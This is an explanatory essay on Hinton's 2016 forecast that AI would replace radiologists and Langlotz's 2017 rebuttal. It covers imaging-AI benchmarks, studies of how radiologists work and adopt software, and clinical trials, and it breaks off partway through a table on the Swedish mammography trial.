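# Curtis Langlotz's response to Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 call to stop training radiologists

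## Hinton's 2016 prediction and the case for it

Radiologists are physicians who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans and report their findings to the patient's doctor. Some also perform image-guided procedures. In October 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who later shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who builds image-reading AI, replied in 2017 that AI would not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used it would replace those who didn't. Economists, doctors and technology executives have argued over the case since, usually because they are interested in how AI will affect other skilled jobs.

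### What Hinton said in Toronto

Hinton made the remark on 27 October 2016 at "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence", a conference that the Creative Destruction Lab held at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. The moderator asked each of the four researchers on his panel what the next five years of research would bring. Hinton began with radiology. He compared anyone working as a radiologist to the cartoon coyote "that's already over the edge of the cliff" but has not yet looked down. He said "People should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "just completely obvious that within five years" deep learning would do better than radiologists.

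Many quotations stop there, leaving out his reason and his hedge. A transcription in the online thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* includes the reason, that the software "can get a lot more experience", though the poster calls the transcription slightly paraphrased. A radiology resident quoting Hinton in The New Republic in 2024 included the hedge: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

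An attendee's account, Synced's *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference* (2017), describes the line as a joke that Hinton often made. When he repeated it to the physician and writer Siddhartha Mukherjee, he said he had tried it at a hospital, where "It did not go down too well" (Mukherjee, *AI versus MD*, 2017). It was better received in Toronto, where the economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers no pushback from the other panellists. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* points out that one of them, Richard Sutton, nods along in the video.

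Those few sentences contain three claims. Hinton forecast that deep learning would do better than radiologists, though he later said he meant only at reading images. He set a date, October 2021 by his short estimate and October 2026 by his long one. He also advised that training stop at once. Later accounts tend to merge these claims. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, says Hinton predicted the end of the profession within five years. The person who posted the transcription took the forecast to mean that by November 2026 deep learning could completely replace radiologists, legal requirements aside. Hinton's forecast, as he worded it, was weaker than that, and he named no test for "better". But he contributed to the confusion, since the Synced attendee heard that the jobs would be gone in five years.

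### Why the forecast was plausible

Computers had analysed medical images since the 1980s. *The role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging research* describes the older procedure, in which experts chose features in advance, such as the shape or area of a tumour, and an algorithm learned to sort images by those features. If the experts left out something that mattered, the program could not use it. Somebody also had to outline the tumour, and different people outlined it differently.

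Deep learning does not need the list of features. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections, or weights. During training, the network outputs an estimate for each image, such as a 30 percent chance of pneumonia. The training program compares the estimate with a doctor's label, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of images, the network has learned its own features, including some that no expert would have thought to write down.

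Radiology seemed to have everything this method needs. The images were already digital, hospitals kept large archives of them, and a scan normally came with a radiologist's written report of what it showed. Wachter (2026), in *Premature Autopsy*, doubts that AI will replace physicians anytime soon, but he grants that few fields of medicine look as vulnerable to it, since so much of the work is matching patterns of digital dots to known diseases. Gans also found the logic compelling at the time, because deep learning makes predictions and diagnosing disease from an image looked like a prediction problem.

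Radiologists' reading volumes illustrate Hinton's point about experience. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that he used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift. Someone who read 200 a shift, for 200 shifts a year, over thirty years would read 1.2 million. A network could in principle train on the pooled archives of many hospitals and pass even that high total before anyone used it on a patient. There is also room to improve on human accuracy, as Smithsonian Magazine gives an estimated error rate of 3 to 5 percent for diagnostic images, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide.

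The case for Hinton's prediction was weakest on labelled data. An archive of a million scans may hold only a handful of examples of a rare disease, and Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, listed scarce training data among the reasons AI had so far done little for patients. Hinton offered a partial answer on the same panel, where, according to Synced, he argued that computing power was getting cheaper faster than datasets were growing, so it made sense to train networks with huge numbers of weights on relatively small datasets. He pointed out that the human brain learns well with about 100 trillion synapses, far more than the number of times a person's eyes fix on something in a lifetime. It's hard to know how far this argument applies in medicine, since a bigger network may learn more from the examples it has but still needs people to supply them.

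Hinton also had a personal reason to want better diagnosis. While he was developing deep-learning methods, his wife learned that she had advanced pancreatic cancer, according to Health Imaging's *AI think piece*, which cites Mukherjee's article. Pancreatic cancer is a good example of what he was hoping for. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic are testing an algorithm that looks for subtle changes in the shape and texture of the pancreas. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that it can detect the cancer up to two years before a conventional diagnosis. If that result holds up on data from other hospitals, the software will do something that radiologists cannot.

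### Other forecasts from 2016

Langlotz, who calls 2016 the peak of the hype, lists three other forecasts like Hinton's from that year, all published before the Toronto panel met. Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who founded Google's deep-learning project, Google Brain, predicted in *The Economist* in June that AI would replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants. The comparison was meant to surprise, because it implied that a decade of specialist training would offer less protection than an office job made up of many small, varied tasks.

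Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel made a more measured claim in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists", the latter being the doctors who examine tissue samples. Emanuel is an oncologist who helped design the Affordable Care Act, so such forecasts came from doctors as well as computer scientists. He and Obermeyer did not say how many people would be needed for the remaining work.

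In October 2016, Richard and Daniel Susskind argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that machines would replace doctors along with other professionals. They reasoned that professional work can be broken down into parts, many of which are routine and don't require "judgment, creativity, or empathy". Hinton's forecast was only about reading images, and software that does this better than radiologists would not necessarily do the rest of their work. His forecast therefore supports his advice to stop training radiologists only if much of the other work is also routine, as the Susskinds argued of professional work in general, or if it is a minor part of the job.

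### Why the advice is a stronger claim than the forecast

According to The New Republic, an American radiologist spends four years in medical school after college, one year in general medicine, four in a radiology residency (hospital training in the specialty) and one or two in a subspecialty fellowship, for a total of ten or eleven years. A student who entered medical school in the autumn of 2016 would have finished in 2026 or 2027, around the time Hinton's longer deadline expired.

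On a charitable reading, this supports Hinton. If software was going to overtake radiologists by 2026, that student would have spent a decade preparing for a job that was disappearing by the time they started it, and a warning was useful only if it came early. His remark that there were already plenty of radiologists fits this reading, since those in practice could cover the work until the software was ready.

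But long training also makes a mistake slow to correct. If residency programmes had closed in 2017 and reopened in 2022, the first new trainees would finish around 2027, or a year or two later with a fellowship. Five years' worth of specialists would be missing for the length of their careers, while older radiologists kept retiring. Training too many radiologists is wasteful and hard on those who trained, but most of them are still doctors and can move to other work, whereas training too few leaves patients waiting for their results. Hinton therefore needed much more confidence to justify the advice than the forecast, but he called both "completely obvious", even though he allowed that his date might be off by a factor of two.

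The advice also depends on hospitals buying the software promptly, regulators and insurers accepting readings made without a radiologist, and the number of scans not growing much. Any of these conditions could fail even if the forecast about image reading came true on schedule. Gans makes a similar distinction between the forecast about diagnosis, which lay within Hinton's expertise, and the advice, which depended on many factors outside it. In *Prediction Machines*, the book they wrote after the conference, he and his co-authors expected people to keep several roles in medical imaging, including interpreting the machine's output and sometimes overruling it. But they cautioned that other specialists might turn out to be better placed than radiologists to fill those roles, which helps Hinton's case a little.

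The resident who wrote in The New Republic was in college in 2016 and knows at least a few people who chose careers other than radiology because of predictions like Hinton's.

### How Hinton revised the claim

Langlotz cites an article that Hinton published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2018 as a sign that the forecasters of 2016 had begun to revise their thinking. Hinton still expected the software to catch up, but later than he had first forecast. According to The New Republic, he predicted in 2023 that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038.

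In May 2025 Hinton told Lohr of *The New York Times* by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and should have made clear that he meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He predicted that within a few years "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would do most image interpretation, and that radiologists would become far more efficient and more accurate. The restriction to image analysis fits his 2016 forecast well enough, but it doesn't fit his comparison of radiologists to the coyote or his advice to stop training them, because both concerned the people who do the job.

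A month later, Hinton gave a reason to expect medical jobs to survive. In an interview covered by Fortune (2025), he said demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people use more of it when it becomes cheaper or easier to get. If doctors became five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much care.

He was blunter in June 2026, calling the forecast "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He attributed part of the error to elasticity, since faster reading makes scans cheaper and doctors then order more of them. He attributed the rest to his ignorance of the job. His picture of a radiologist came from a former student, a qualified doctor who didn't particularly like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton conceded only that he had been "way early" about image reading itself. He expected the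 software to keep improving because it sees far more data than any radiologist, and eventually to read nearly all scans, with radiologists perhaps stepping in on a few very tricky ones. He said he did not know for sure whether there would be fewer radiologists than today. He also remembered making the original remark in a hospital lecture, not in public, which may be true of an earlier telling but not of the one in Toronto.

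Elastic demand for scans protects radiologists' jobs as long as a radiologist takes part in every reading. If AI halves the time per scan and the number of scans doubles, total hours stay the same. But if AI ends up reading nearly all scans alone, extra scans add almost no work for radiologists, and their jobs then depend on their other duties. As of 2026, Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans alone, but he gives no deadline and no longer presses his advice to stop training radiologists.

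### Curtis Langlotz

Langlotz has a medical degree, a master's in artificial intelligence and a doctorate in medical information science, all from Stanford. When Book (2024) interviewed him, he was a professor of radiology, medicine and biomedical data science there, directed the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging, and had just begun a term as president of the Radiological Society of North America. His laboratory builds image-reading models by training them to predict a hidden part of a scan or to detect whether a scan and a report match. He has founded several health-technology companies, and his 2019 editorial disclosed a consulting fee from whiterabbit.ai, stock options in that company and in Nines.ai, GalileoCDS and Bunker Hill, and contracts for AI research from GE, Philips and Siemens. A radiologist has a stake in the survival of radiology, and a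 holder of such options gains if hospitals buy AI. Langlotz predicts that radiologists will keep their jobs and use AI to do them, which would suit both interests.

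## Langlotz's answer that radiology is more than spotting a disease

Langlotz answered Hinton on 27 November 2017, in a talk at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America in Chicago. According to *RSNA 2017*, an account from his own centre, Stanford AIMI, he began with Hinton's coyote remark and later said that AI would never replace radiologists, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". He made the case again in a May 2019 editorial in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*.

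Langlotz argued that radiologists recognise far more conditions than any AI does, that they have mastered new machines before, and that automation tends to change jobs rather than abolish them. He also compared AI to an aircraft's autopilot and cited the failure of earlier mammography software, but these points mainly concern whether a human must check the AI's work.

### The long tail of rare diseases

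In 2019 researchers usually compared AI with radiologists on one disease or a small set of them. Langlotz thought this badly understated the job. He cited a catalogue of radiology diagnoses with nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and for things a radiologist may see on an image, linked by more than 50,000 causal relations. For example, one relation might link a certain disease to an enlarged spleen. A radiologist who sees an enlarged spleen has to work out which of many possible diseases caused it.

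Rare diseases are so numerous that together they make up a significant share of what radiologists must recognise. Langlotz's examples from this long tail include sickle cell disease and a lymphatic disorder that can follow a transplant. Using doctors' slang, he wrote that AI was good at horses (common diagnoses) but "a long way from recognizing zebras" (rare ones).

His description still fits most products on sale. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* says a typical product answers one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest CT shows lung nodules. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. But the catalogue overstates the gap because it counts signs as well as diseases. Langlotz also didn't say how many of its entries a working radiologist would recognise.

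AI can now check a scan for many conditions at once. On 18 September 2026 the journal *Science* published *RADAR*, a paper from Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University's medical school and other institutions. The software, also called RADAR, looks for 146 findings in 18 structures on contrast-enhanced CT scans of the abdomen. Its developers trained it on more than 400,000 examinations and the radiologists' reports on them. RADAR first locates each organ, then learns to match that part of the scan with its description in the report, so doctors did not have to label the images by hand.

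Labelling was a major reason earlier tools were narrow. DAMO Academy says a single-disease model usually takes two years to build, according to *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. At that rate, a team building 146 such models one after another would need almost 300 years.

RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 on nearly 40,000 routine examinations. AUC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has a finding than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The developers also compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions on scans from 300 patients. On average, it outperformed 23 of them, and the three who did slightly better were all senior. Image-reading software often does worse away from the hospital that supplied its training data, by as much as 20 percentage points according to Works in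 Progress. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) reports only a small drop for RADAR, to an average AUC of about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals.

These results make the first half of Langlotz's argument out of date for abdominal CT, since one model now covers a wide range of conditions about as well as specialists do. Merlin, another general-purpose model for abdominal CT, was trained on scans from Langlotz's own university and beat other tools at the tasks those tools were built for, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026). AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026) describes a similar effort for the brain.

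An average over 146 findings can be high even if results on the least common ones are poor, and 300 patients is a small sample for so many findings. Learning from reports also doesn't add examples of rare diseases. A disease that shows up once in 100,000 scans would appear about four times in RADAR's training set.

Although 146 is less than one percent of 20,000, that ratio understates how much of radiology RADAR covers. *Jolia* (2026), which describes another CT model, sorts the findings in reports into 172 categories for the abdomen and 80 for the chest. Compared with those, RADAR's list is fairly complete as a set of broad categories, although one category can contain many different rare diseases.

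AI models can also score well by using the wrong evidence. Fayad and Mei (2026), in *ORGANIC-3D*, digitally erased organs from CT scans and checked whether AI models withdrew their findings about those organs. The best existing model withdrew at most 69 percent and kept reporting the rest, even though the organs were no longer in the image. Such a model may be relying on what usually accompanies a disease, which works for common patterns but is likely to fail on unusual ones. A model that Fayad and Mei trained partly on edited scans withdrew 96 to 99 percent, which suggests developers can fix much of the problem.

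Tests of general-purpose chatbots on deliberately difficult cases give a second measure of progress. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (September 2025), Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported that radiologists diagnosed 83 percent of such cases correctly, trainees 45 percent and GPT-5 30 percent. The same team reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51 percent by 20 November.

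The team's second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also requires a confidence rating. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. The radiologists' lead on hard cases therefore came largely from knowing when they were unsure. This is valuable with rare diseases, where the right response is often to ask for another test or opinion.

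Results for specialised medical models conflict. Harrison.ai says its Harrison.Rad 1.5 was the only model to pass part of the exam that certifies British radiologists, Axis Imaging News reports. In RadLE 2.0, models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. RadLE deserves more weight because Harrison.ai was describing its own product.

Langlotz was right about the AI of 2019. The "long way" he said AI had to go is now much shorter, and the long tail of rare diseases protects radiologists only to the extent that those diseases are too rare for software to learn.

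### Whether MRI is a fair precedent

When the first MRI scanners appeared, their images showed abnormalities so clearly that some people expected radiologists to become unnecessary. They thought a patient would leave the scanner with an obvious result and a primary care doctor would take over. In practice, the machines needed extensive configuration before their images could settle a diagnosis. They also produced artefacts, patterns that come from the machine and can look like disease. Radiologists learned the physics, which became part of their training, and Langlotz expected them to master AI in the same way.

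The comparison works well for artefacts. AI has its own characteristic errors. A radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image. Someone who knows the software will discount that label at once.

But even a perfect MRI scanner produces images that somebody has to interpret, so every new scanner made work for radiologists. AI does the interpreting itself. It would preserve as much work as MRI did only if checking its readings took about as long as reading the scans from scratch, or if cheaper readings led doctors to order many more scans. Checking may well take that long while a tool is unreliable, but it should get faster as the tool improves.

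Langlotz also hoped AI would let doctors who are not radiologists draw on specialist expertise in underserved areas, perhaps on their phones, which is close to what people once predicted for MRI. In a place with no radiologist, that would help patients without putting anyone out of work. But the same software would also work in places with plenty of radiologists, where it could threaten their jobs.

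### What happened to the bank tellers

Langlotz argued that cash machines never replaced bank tellers, who are a standard example of workers replaced by a machine. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 485,000 to 527,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 600,500 tellers in 2008 and projected 638,000 for 2018. According to Langlotz, tellers had moved from routine withdrawals and deposits to more interesting transactions.

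The number of teller jobs had fallen to 339,200 by 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page. That is 44 percent below the 2008 count and 30 percent below the 1985 figure. The bureau projects 294,500 for 2035. It explains that teller jobs grew because banks were opening branches, but the number of branches declined after customers began to bank online and deposit cheques by phone. It expects newer cash machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers in each remaining branch.

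The example therefore supports Langlotz for more than twenty years and then counts against him. Cash machines took over part of the teller's work, but customers still came to the branch for the rest. Online banking made many of those visits unnecessary. Software that measures a tumour or drafts a report for a radiologist to sign resembles the cash machine, while autonomous reading, in which AI interprets a scan and no human reviews it, is closer to online banking.

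Langlotz also borrowed a list of *New York Times* headlines from 1928 to 2017 that warned of machines taking jobs, and noted that employment had kept growing. This is a good answer to people who expect mass unemployment, but it is weak evidence about radiologists, because total employment can grow while one occupation shrinks, as happened with the tellers.

### What the slogan leaves open

Langlotz's slogan is about which radiologists will have jobs, and it leaves open how many. Suppose a region has 100 radiologists and AI lets each of them read twice as many scans. If the number of scans stays the same, 50 radiologists who use AI can do all the work. If the 50 who lose their jobs are the ones who refused to use AI, the slogan will have come true even though half the region's radiologists are out of work. The elastic demand that Hinton now cites could keep all 100 employed, provided they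 all use AI. Langlotz's December 2025 forecast allows for a large fall in the hours needed for a given number of scans.

Mazurowski (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence May Cause a Significant Disruption to the Radiology Workforce*, made the case for taking large job losses seriously three months after the editorial appeared. He observed that radiologists generally dismissed the idea, and he examined six of their usual arguments:

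- AI will never match radiologists' performance.
- Radiologists do more than interpret images.
- If AI takes over much of the reading, radiologists will spend the time with patients and other doctors.
- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would never let machines do a radiologist's work.
- The problems of legal liability would be insurmountable.
- Patients would never fully trust an algorithm.

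Mazurowski found some merit in some of these arguments but concluded that none ruled out a significant disruption. He called disruption a real possibility, a much weaker claim than Hinton's and so easier to defend. In his editorial, Langlotz was more careful than those who make the first argument on the list. He wrote that AI was far from matching radiologists' range but didn't say it never would. The second and third arguments depend on what radiologists do all day, which researchers have measured.

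### How radiologists spend the day

*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, a 2025 forecast by Langlotz and colleagues, uses a breakdown of the working day from earlier research. Morton gives the full list in *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?*

| Activity | Share of the day |
|---|---|
| Performing and interpreting studies | 66.7% |
| Protocoling (deciding how a scan should be done) | 5.5% |
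| Contact with nurses and the technologists who run the scanners | 3.9% |
| Contact with fellow radiologists | 3.7% |
| Contact with the doctors and others treating the patient | 3.3% |
| Questions about orders | 0.7% |
| Contact with patients | 0.2% |
| Other work | 6.8% |
| Personal time | 9.1% |

In an eight-hour day, 0.2 percent is about one minute. All the communication in the table, including answering questions about orders, adds up to less than an hour. If AI took over most of the reading, hospitals would have to want and pay for far more conversations with patients and colleagues to fill the time radiologists gained.

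The 66.7 percent includes performing procedures as well as reading images. It may also be too low for an ordinary practice. Langlotz and colleagues thought their figures probably leaned towards academic hospitals, so they repeated the calculation with interpretation and reporting at 80 percent of the day. Their estimate of the hours AI would save changed little.

Works in Progress gives a much lower number and concludes that radiologists spend most of their day on other things. It cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, where radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. A reader objected that much of the remainder was teaching and image-guided procedures, which many radiologists don't do, and that the total included meals. The objection is a good one, since reading images is probably most of the job for a radiologist who neither teaches nor performs procedures.

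Many radiologists spend most of the day reading images, so they might not have enough other work to stay busy if AI took over reading. Langlotz's case therefore depends heavily on reading being too varied for AI to do alone, a premise that RADAR and the newer chatbots have weakened.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, doubts that a job should be thought of as a sum of tasks. In a 2025 remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he said he knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI, yet their numbers were growing. He suspects that few people could divide their own job into tasks so completely that automating each one would automate the whole job. His claim that AI matched radiologists at every task he knew of was too strong, because radiologists were well ahead of every model in the first RadLE results a month or two later. His suspicion about dividing up jobs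 may still be right, and it would support Langlotz's argument even if AI learned to handle the long tail. For example, a breakdown of how radiologists spend their day can't show how much a short call to a surgeon depends on having read the scan oneself.

### Amodei's claim that the technical work has gone

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the job very differently on a podcast posted on 22 February 2026. He said AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans but there were no fewer radiologists, because "the most highly technical part of the job has gone away" and they now walk patients through their scans. The breakdown of the day that Langlotz and colleagues had published two months earlier contradicts that description almost completely. Reading and performing studies took up two thirds of the day, and talking to patients took about a minute.

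Radiologists were scathing. Ben White, a neuroradiologist in Dallas, objected to Amodei's use of the past tense for something that "simply has not happened", and wrote that the technical part of the job had not meaningfully changed. Maxim Saksonov, a radiologist in Thailand, said AI had added another layer to the workload. Others quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO's recent comments about the specialty* accused AI executives of exaggerating to attract investors. White's objection holds whatever Amodei's motive was.

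Amodei's claim about accuracy is harder to dismiss than his account of the job. RADAR beat most of the radiologists in its test, but only on abdominal CT and seven months after he spoke. On the hard cases of RadLE 2.0, Claude Fable 5, made by Amodei's company, had the best overall score of any model but scored well below the radiologists.

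## Slow adoption and the need for a human check

In his 2019 editorial, Langlotz also gave a reason to doubt that AI would change radiology quickly, however many diseases it learned to recognise. Many radiologists had already bought an earlier generation of image-reading software, and their patients had gained almost nothing from it.

### The mammography software of the 1990s

Research in the 1990s showed that radiologists varied widely in how well they read mammograms. US lawmakers responded partly by paying extra for computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on an image for a radiologist to judge. According to Works in Progress, the FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began paying for it in 2001. Radiologists earned $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010 they used it on about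 74 percent of US mammograms.

Early trials suggested that computer-aided detection (CAD) would help radiologists find more cancers with few drawbacks, but it didn't do so in ordinary clinics. Researchers examined 430,000 screening mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted CAD, doctors performed 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Langlotz cited later evidence that CAD had no appreciable effect on radiologists' accuracy. He suspected that they had learned to ignore it because it gave so many false alarms.

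A 2004 experiment suggests that some mammogram readers trusted computer-aided detection (CAD) too much. Twenty breast screening specialists who used it found barely half of the cancers, while a second group found 68 percent on the same films without it. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark, so many of the specialists probably took the absence of a mark to mean there was no cancer.

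Medicare paid extra for CAD for seventeen years, until 2018. The payment gave radiologists a reason to use the software whether or not it helped, so wide use of a tool is poor evidence that it works.

### Clearances, use and liability since 2019

In 2019 Langlotz attributed AI's small effect on patient care to scarce training data and the "sluggish march to regulatory approval". Approval is no longer slow for most products. The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, 76 percent of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, counts 25 AI radiology products on the US market in 2016 and 253 new approvals in the past year.

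Nearly all AI devices reach the market through a streamlined route called 510(k), including 1,376 of the 1,430 covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The maker of an assistive tool has to show only that the tool performs as well as a product already on sale. A team at MIT found registered prospective trials for 2.5 percent of all AI devices and 0.3 percent of those in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. CAD's failure became visible only when researchers studied it in working clinics, and hardly any of today's tools have had a comparable test.

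Estimates of AI use in radiology depend on what they measure. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, while Issue Number One puts routine use in the United States at about 30 percent in 2025. In Britain, 75 percent of radiology departments use AI to identify features on scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*, which covers the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census. These figures are compatible, since a department counts as a user even if it runs only one tool on one type of scan.

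Many of these users save no time. Langlotz said in July 2026 that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, "because we need to track down all of the detections" and decide which are real (Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026)). For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 scans show a disease, and that the software catches 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the healthy scans. The radiologist then has to sort 9 correct flags from about 50 false ones, and still has to read the other scans. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that he makes more decisions every day because of AI. In the British census, report drafting reduced workload more often than any other radiology use of AI, but only 24 percent of departments reported a reduction.

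Software that reads scans without a radiologist faces much stricter rules. Its maker must show the FDA that the software will reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or is otherwise beyond what it can read reliably, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Malpractice insurers are also wary. Works in Progress quotes typical contract language that covers only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician", and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

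A manufacturer can get around the insurance problem by accepting the risk itself. Digital Diagnostics sells IDx-DR, software that works without a doctor to check photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. If a clinic follows the label exactly, the company covers damages caused by the software's mistakes. A radiology company could make the same offer if it were confident enough in its product, so liability need not be a permanent barrier, though someone has to bear the cost.

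### The autopilot and the human-plus-machine claim

Langlotz compared the future reading room to a cockpit. An autopilot handles the tedious parts of a flight and instruments warn of trouble, but when a sensor fails, a trained pilot can "look out the window and countermand the system". Similarly, AI would search for lung nodules, measure tumours and suggest diagnoses, but the radiologist would make the final judgement.

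The window matters in the analogy because it gives the pilot information that doesn't come from the broken sensor. A radiologist who checks AI can consult the patient's history and earlier scans, but mostly has to look again at the same image the software read. The check therefore depends on the radiologist's own reading skill, which may fade with disuse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. After doctors had used AI routinely, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4 percent before. The study was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

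Langlotz's main reason for keeping the radiologist is that "A human plus a machine is better than either one alone". He said this had been true since he began studying AI in the 1980s (Stanford University's *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post*). In an example he gave Knowable Magazine, AI detects 95 percent of lung nodules and radiologists detect 90 percent. He argued that dropping the radiologists would be a mistake because they would catch some of the 5 percent that the AI missed.

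A radiologist can catch most of the nodules an AI misses if their errors are independent. If the AI misses 50 of 1,000 nodules, a radiologist who finds 90% of nodules would catch 45 of those 50, and the pair would miss only 5. But some nodules are so faint that both miss them, and a radiologist who trusts the software may search less carefully. The radiologist also has to reject the AI's false alarms without rejecting its correct findings.

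CAD, which Langlotz discusses in his own editorial, is a counterexample to his claim. If CAD had no appreciable effect on accuracy, radiologists who used it did no better than those who didn't, and in the 2004 experiment the readers with CAD did worse. His claim can't be true of every system since the 1980s, and whether it holds today depends on how radiologists use the software.

### Learning or deference in the pulmonary embolism study

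*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides the most detailed record of radiologists working with AI. Between August 2019 and July 2022, a large academic health system introduced software at eight sites to detect pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots that block arteries in the lungs. Without treatment, they kill more than 30 percent of patients. When the software found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area. The researchers tracked 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024 and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports.

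Radiologists agreed with the software on 97 percent of the scans it marked as clear and 84 percent of those it flagged. They rejected 30 percent of its flags in the first year and 12 percent by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off.

One explanation is that radiologists learned from experience that the flags were usually right. Another is automation bias, in which people gradually stop checking a machine that seems reliable. The hospital may also have encouraged agreement to reduce its legal risk. The data fit all three explanations, because nobody independently established which flags were correct. Follow-up scans don't show this either, since only 3.8 percent of patients had one within 30 days, and a clot can dissolve under treatment in that time.

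Differences between radiologists offer some hints about whether they were deferring to the software. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20 percent to zero, but this is weak evidence of deference. The median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and saw perhaps seven flags a year, so accepting all of them is unremarkable. The radiologists most inclined to disagree with the software rejected about 65 percent of its flags at first, 30 percent by the second year and about 50 percent by the fifth. If radiologists had generally become more deferential, that rate would not have risen again. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and medical AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that radiologists trust a tool too much if they accept 99 percent of its results when it is known to be 95 percent accurate. Applying her test to this hospital would require an independent measure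 of the software's accuracy there.

Experiments have found that doctors can rely on AI too little or too much. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a test in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI too little weight. Sánchez describes studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and one in which bad advice misled even doctors with training in AI.

The embolism study gives little support to the claim that a radiologist using software does better than a radiologist alone. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.11 percent of scans before the software arrived and 10.25 percent afterwards, and death rates were roughly unchanged. The number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the time from order to diagnosis changed little. The software may have made radiologists more productive, but fewer radiologists were signing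 the reports in the later period, so changes in staffing could also explain the increase.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Much better evidence for Langlotz comes from a randomised trial called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other kind, AI estimated the risk of cancer and sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, who could also see what the software had detected. About 90 percent of the mammograms in the AI group needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

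The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines the final results with detection rates that Sánchez quotes from an earlier paper on the trial.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
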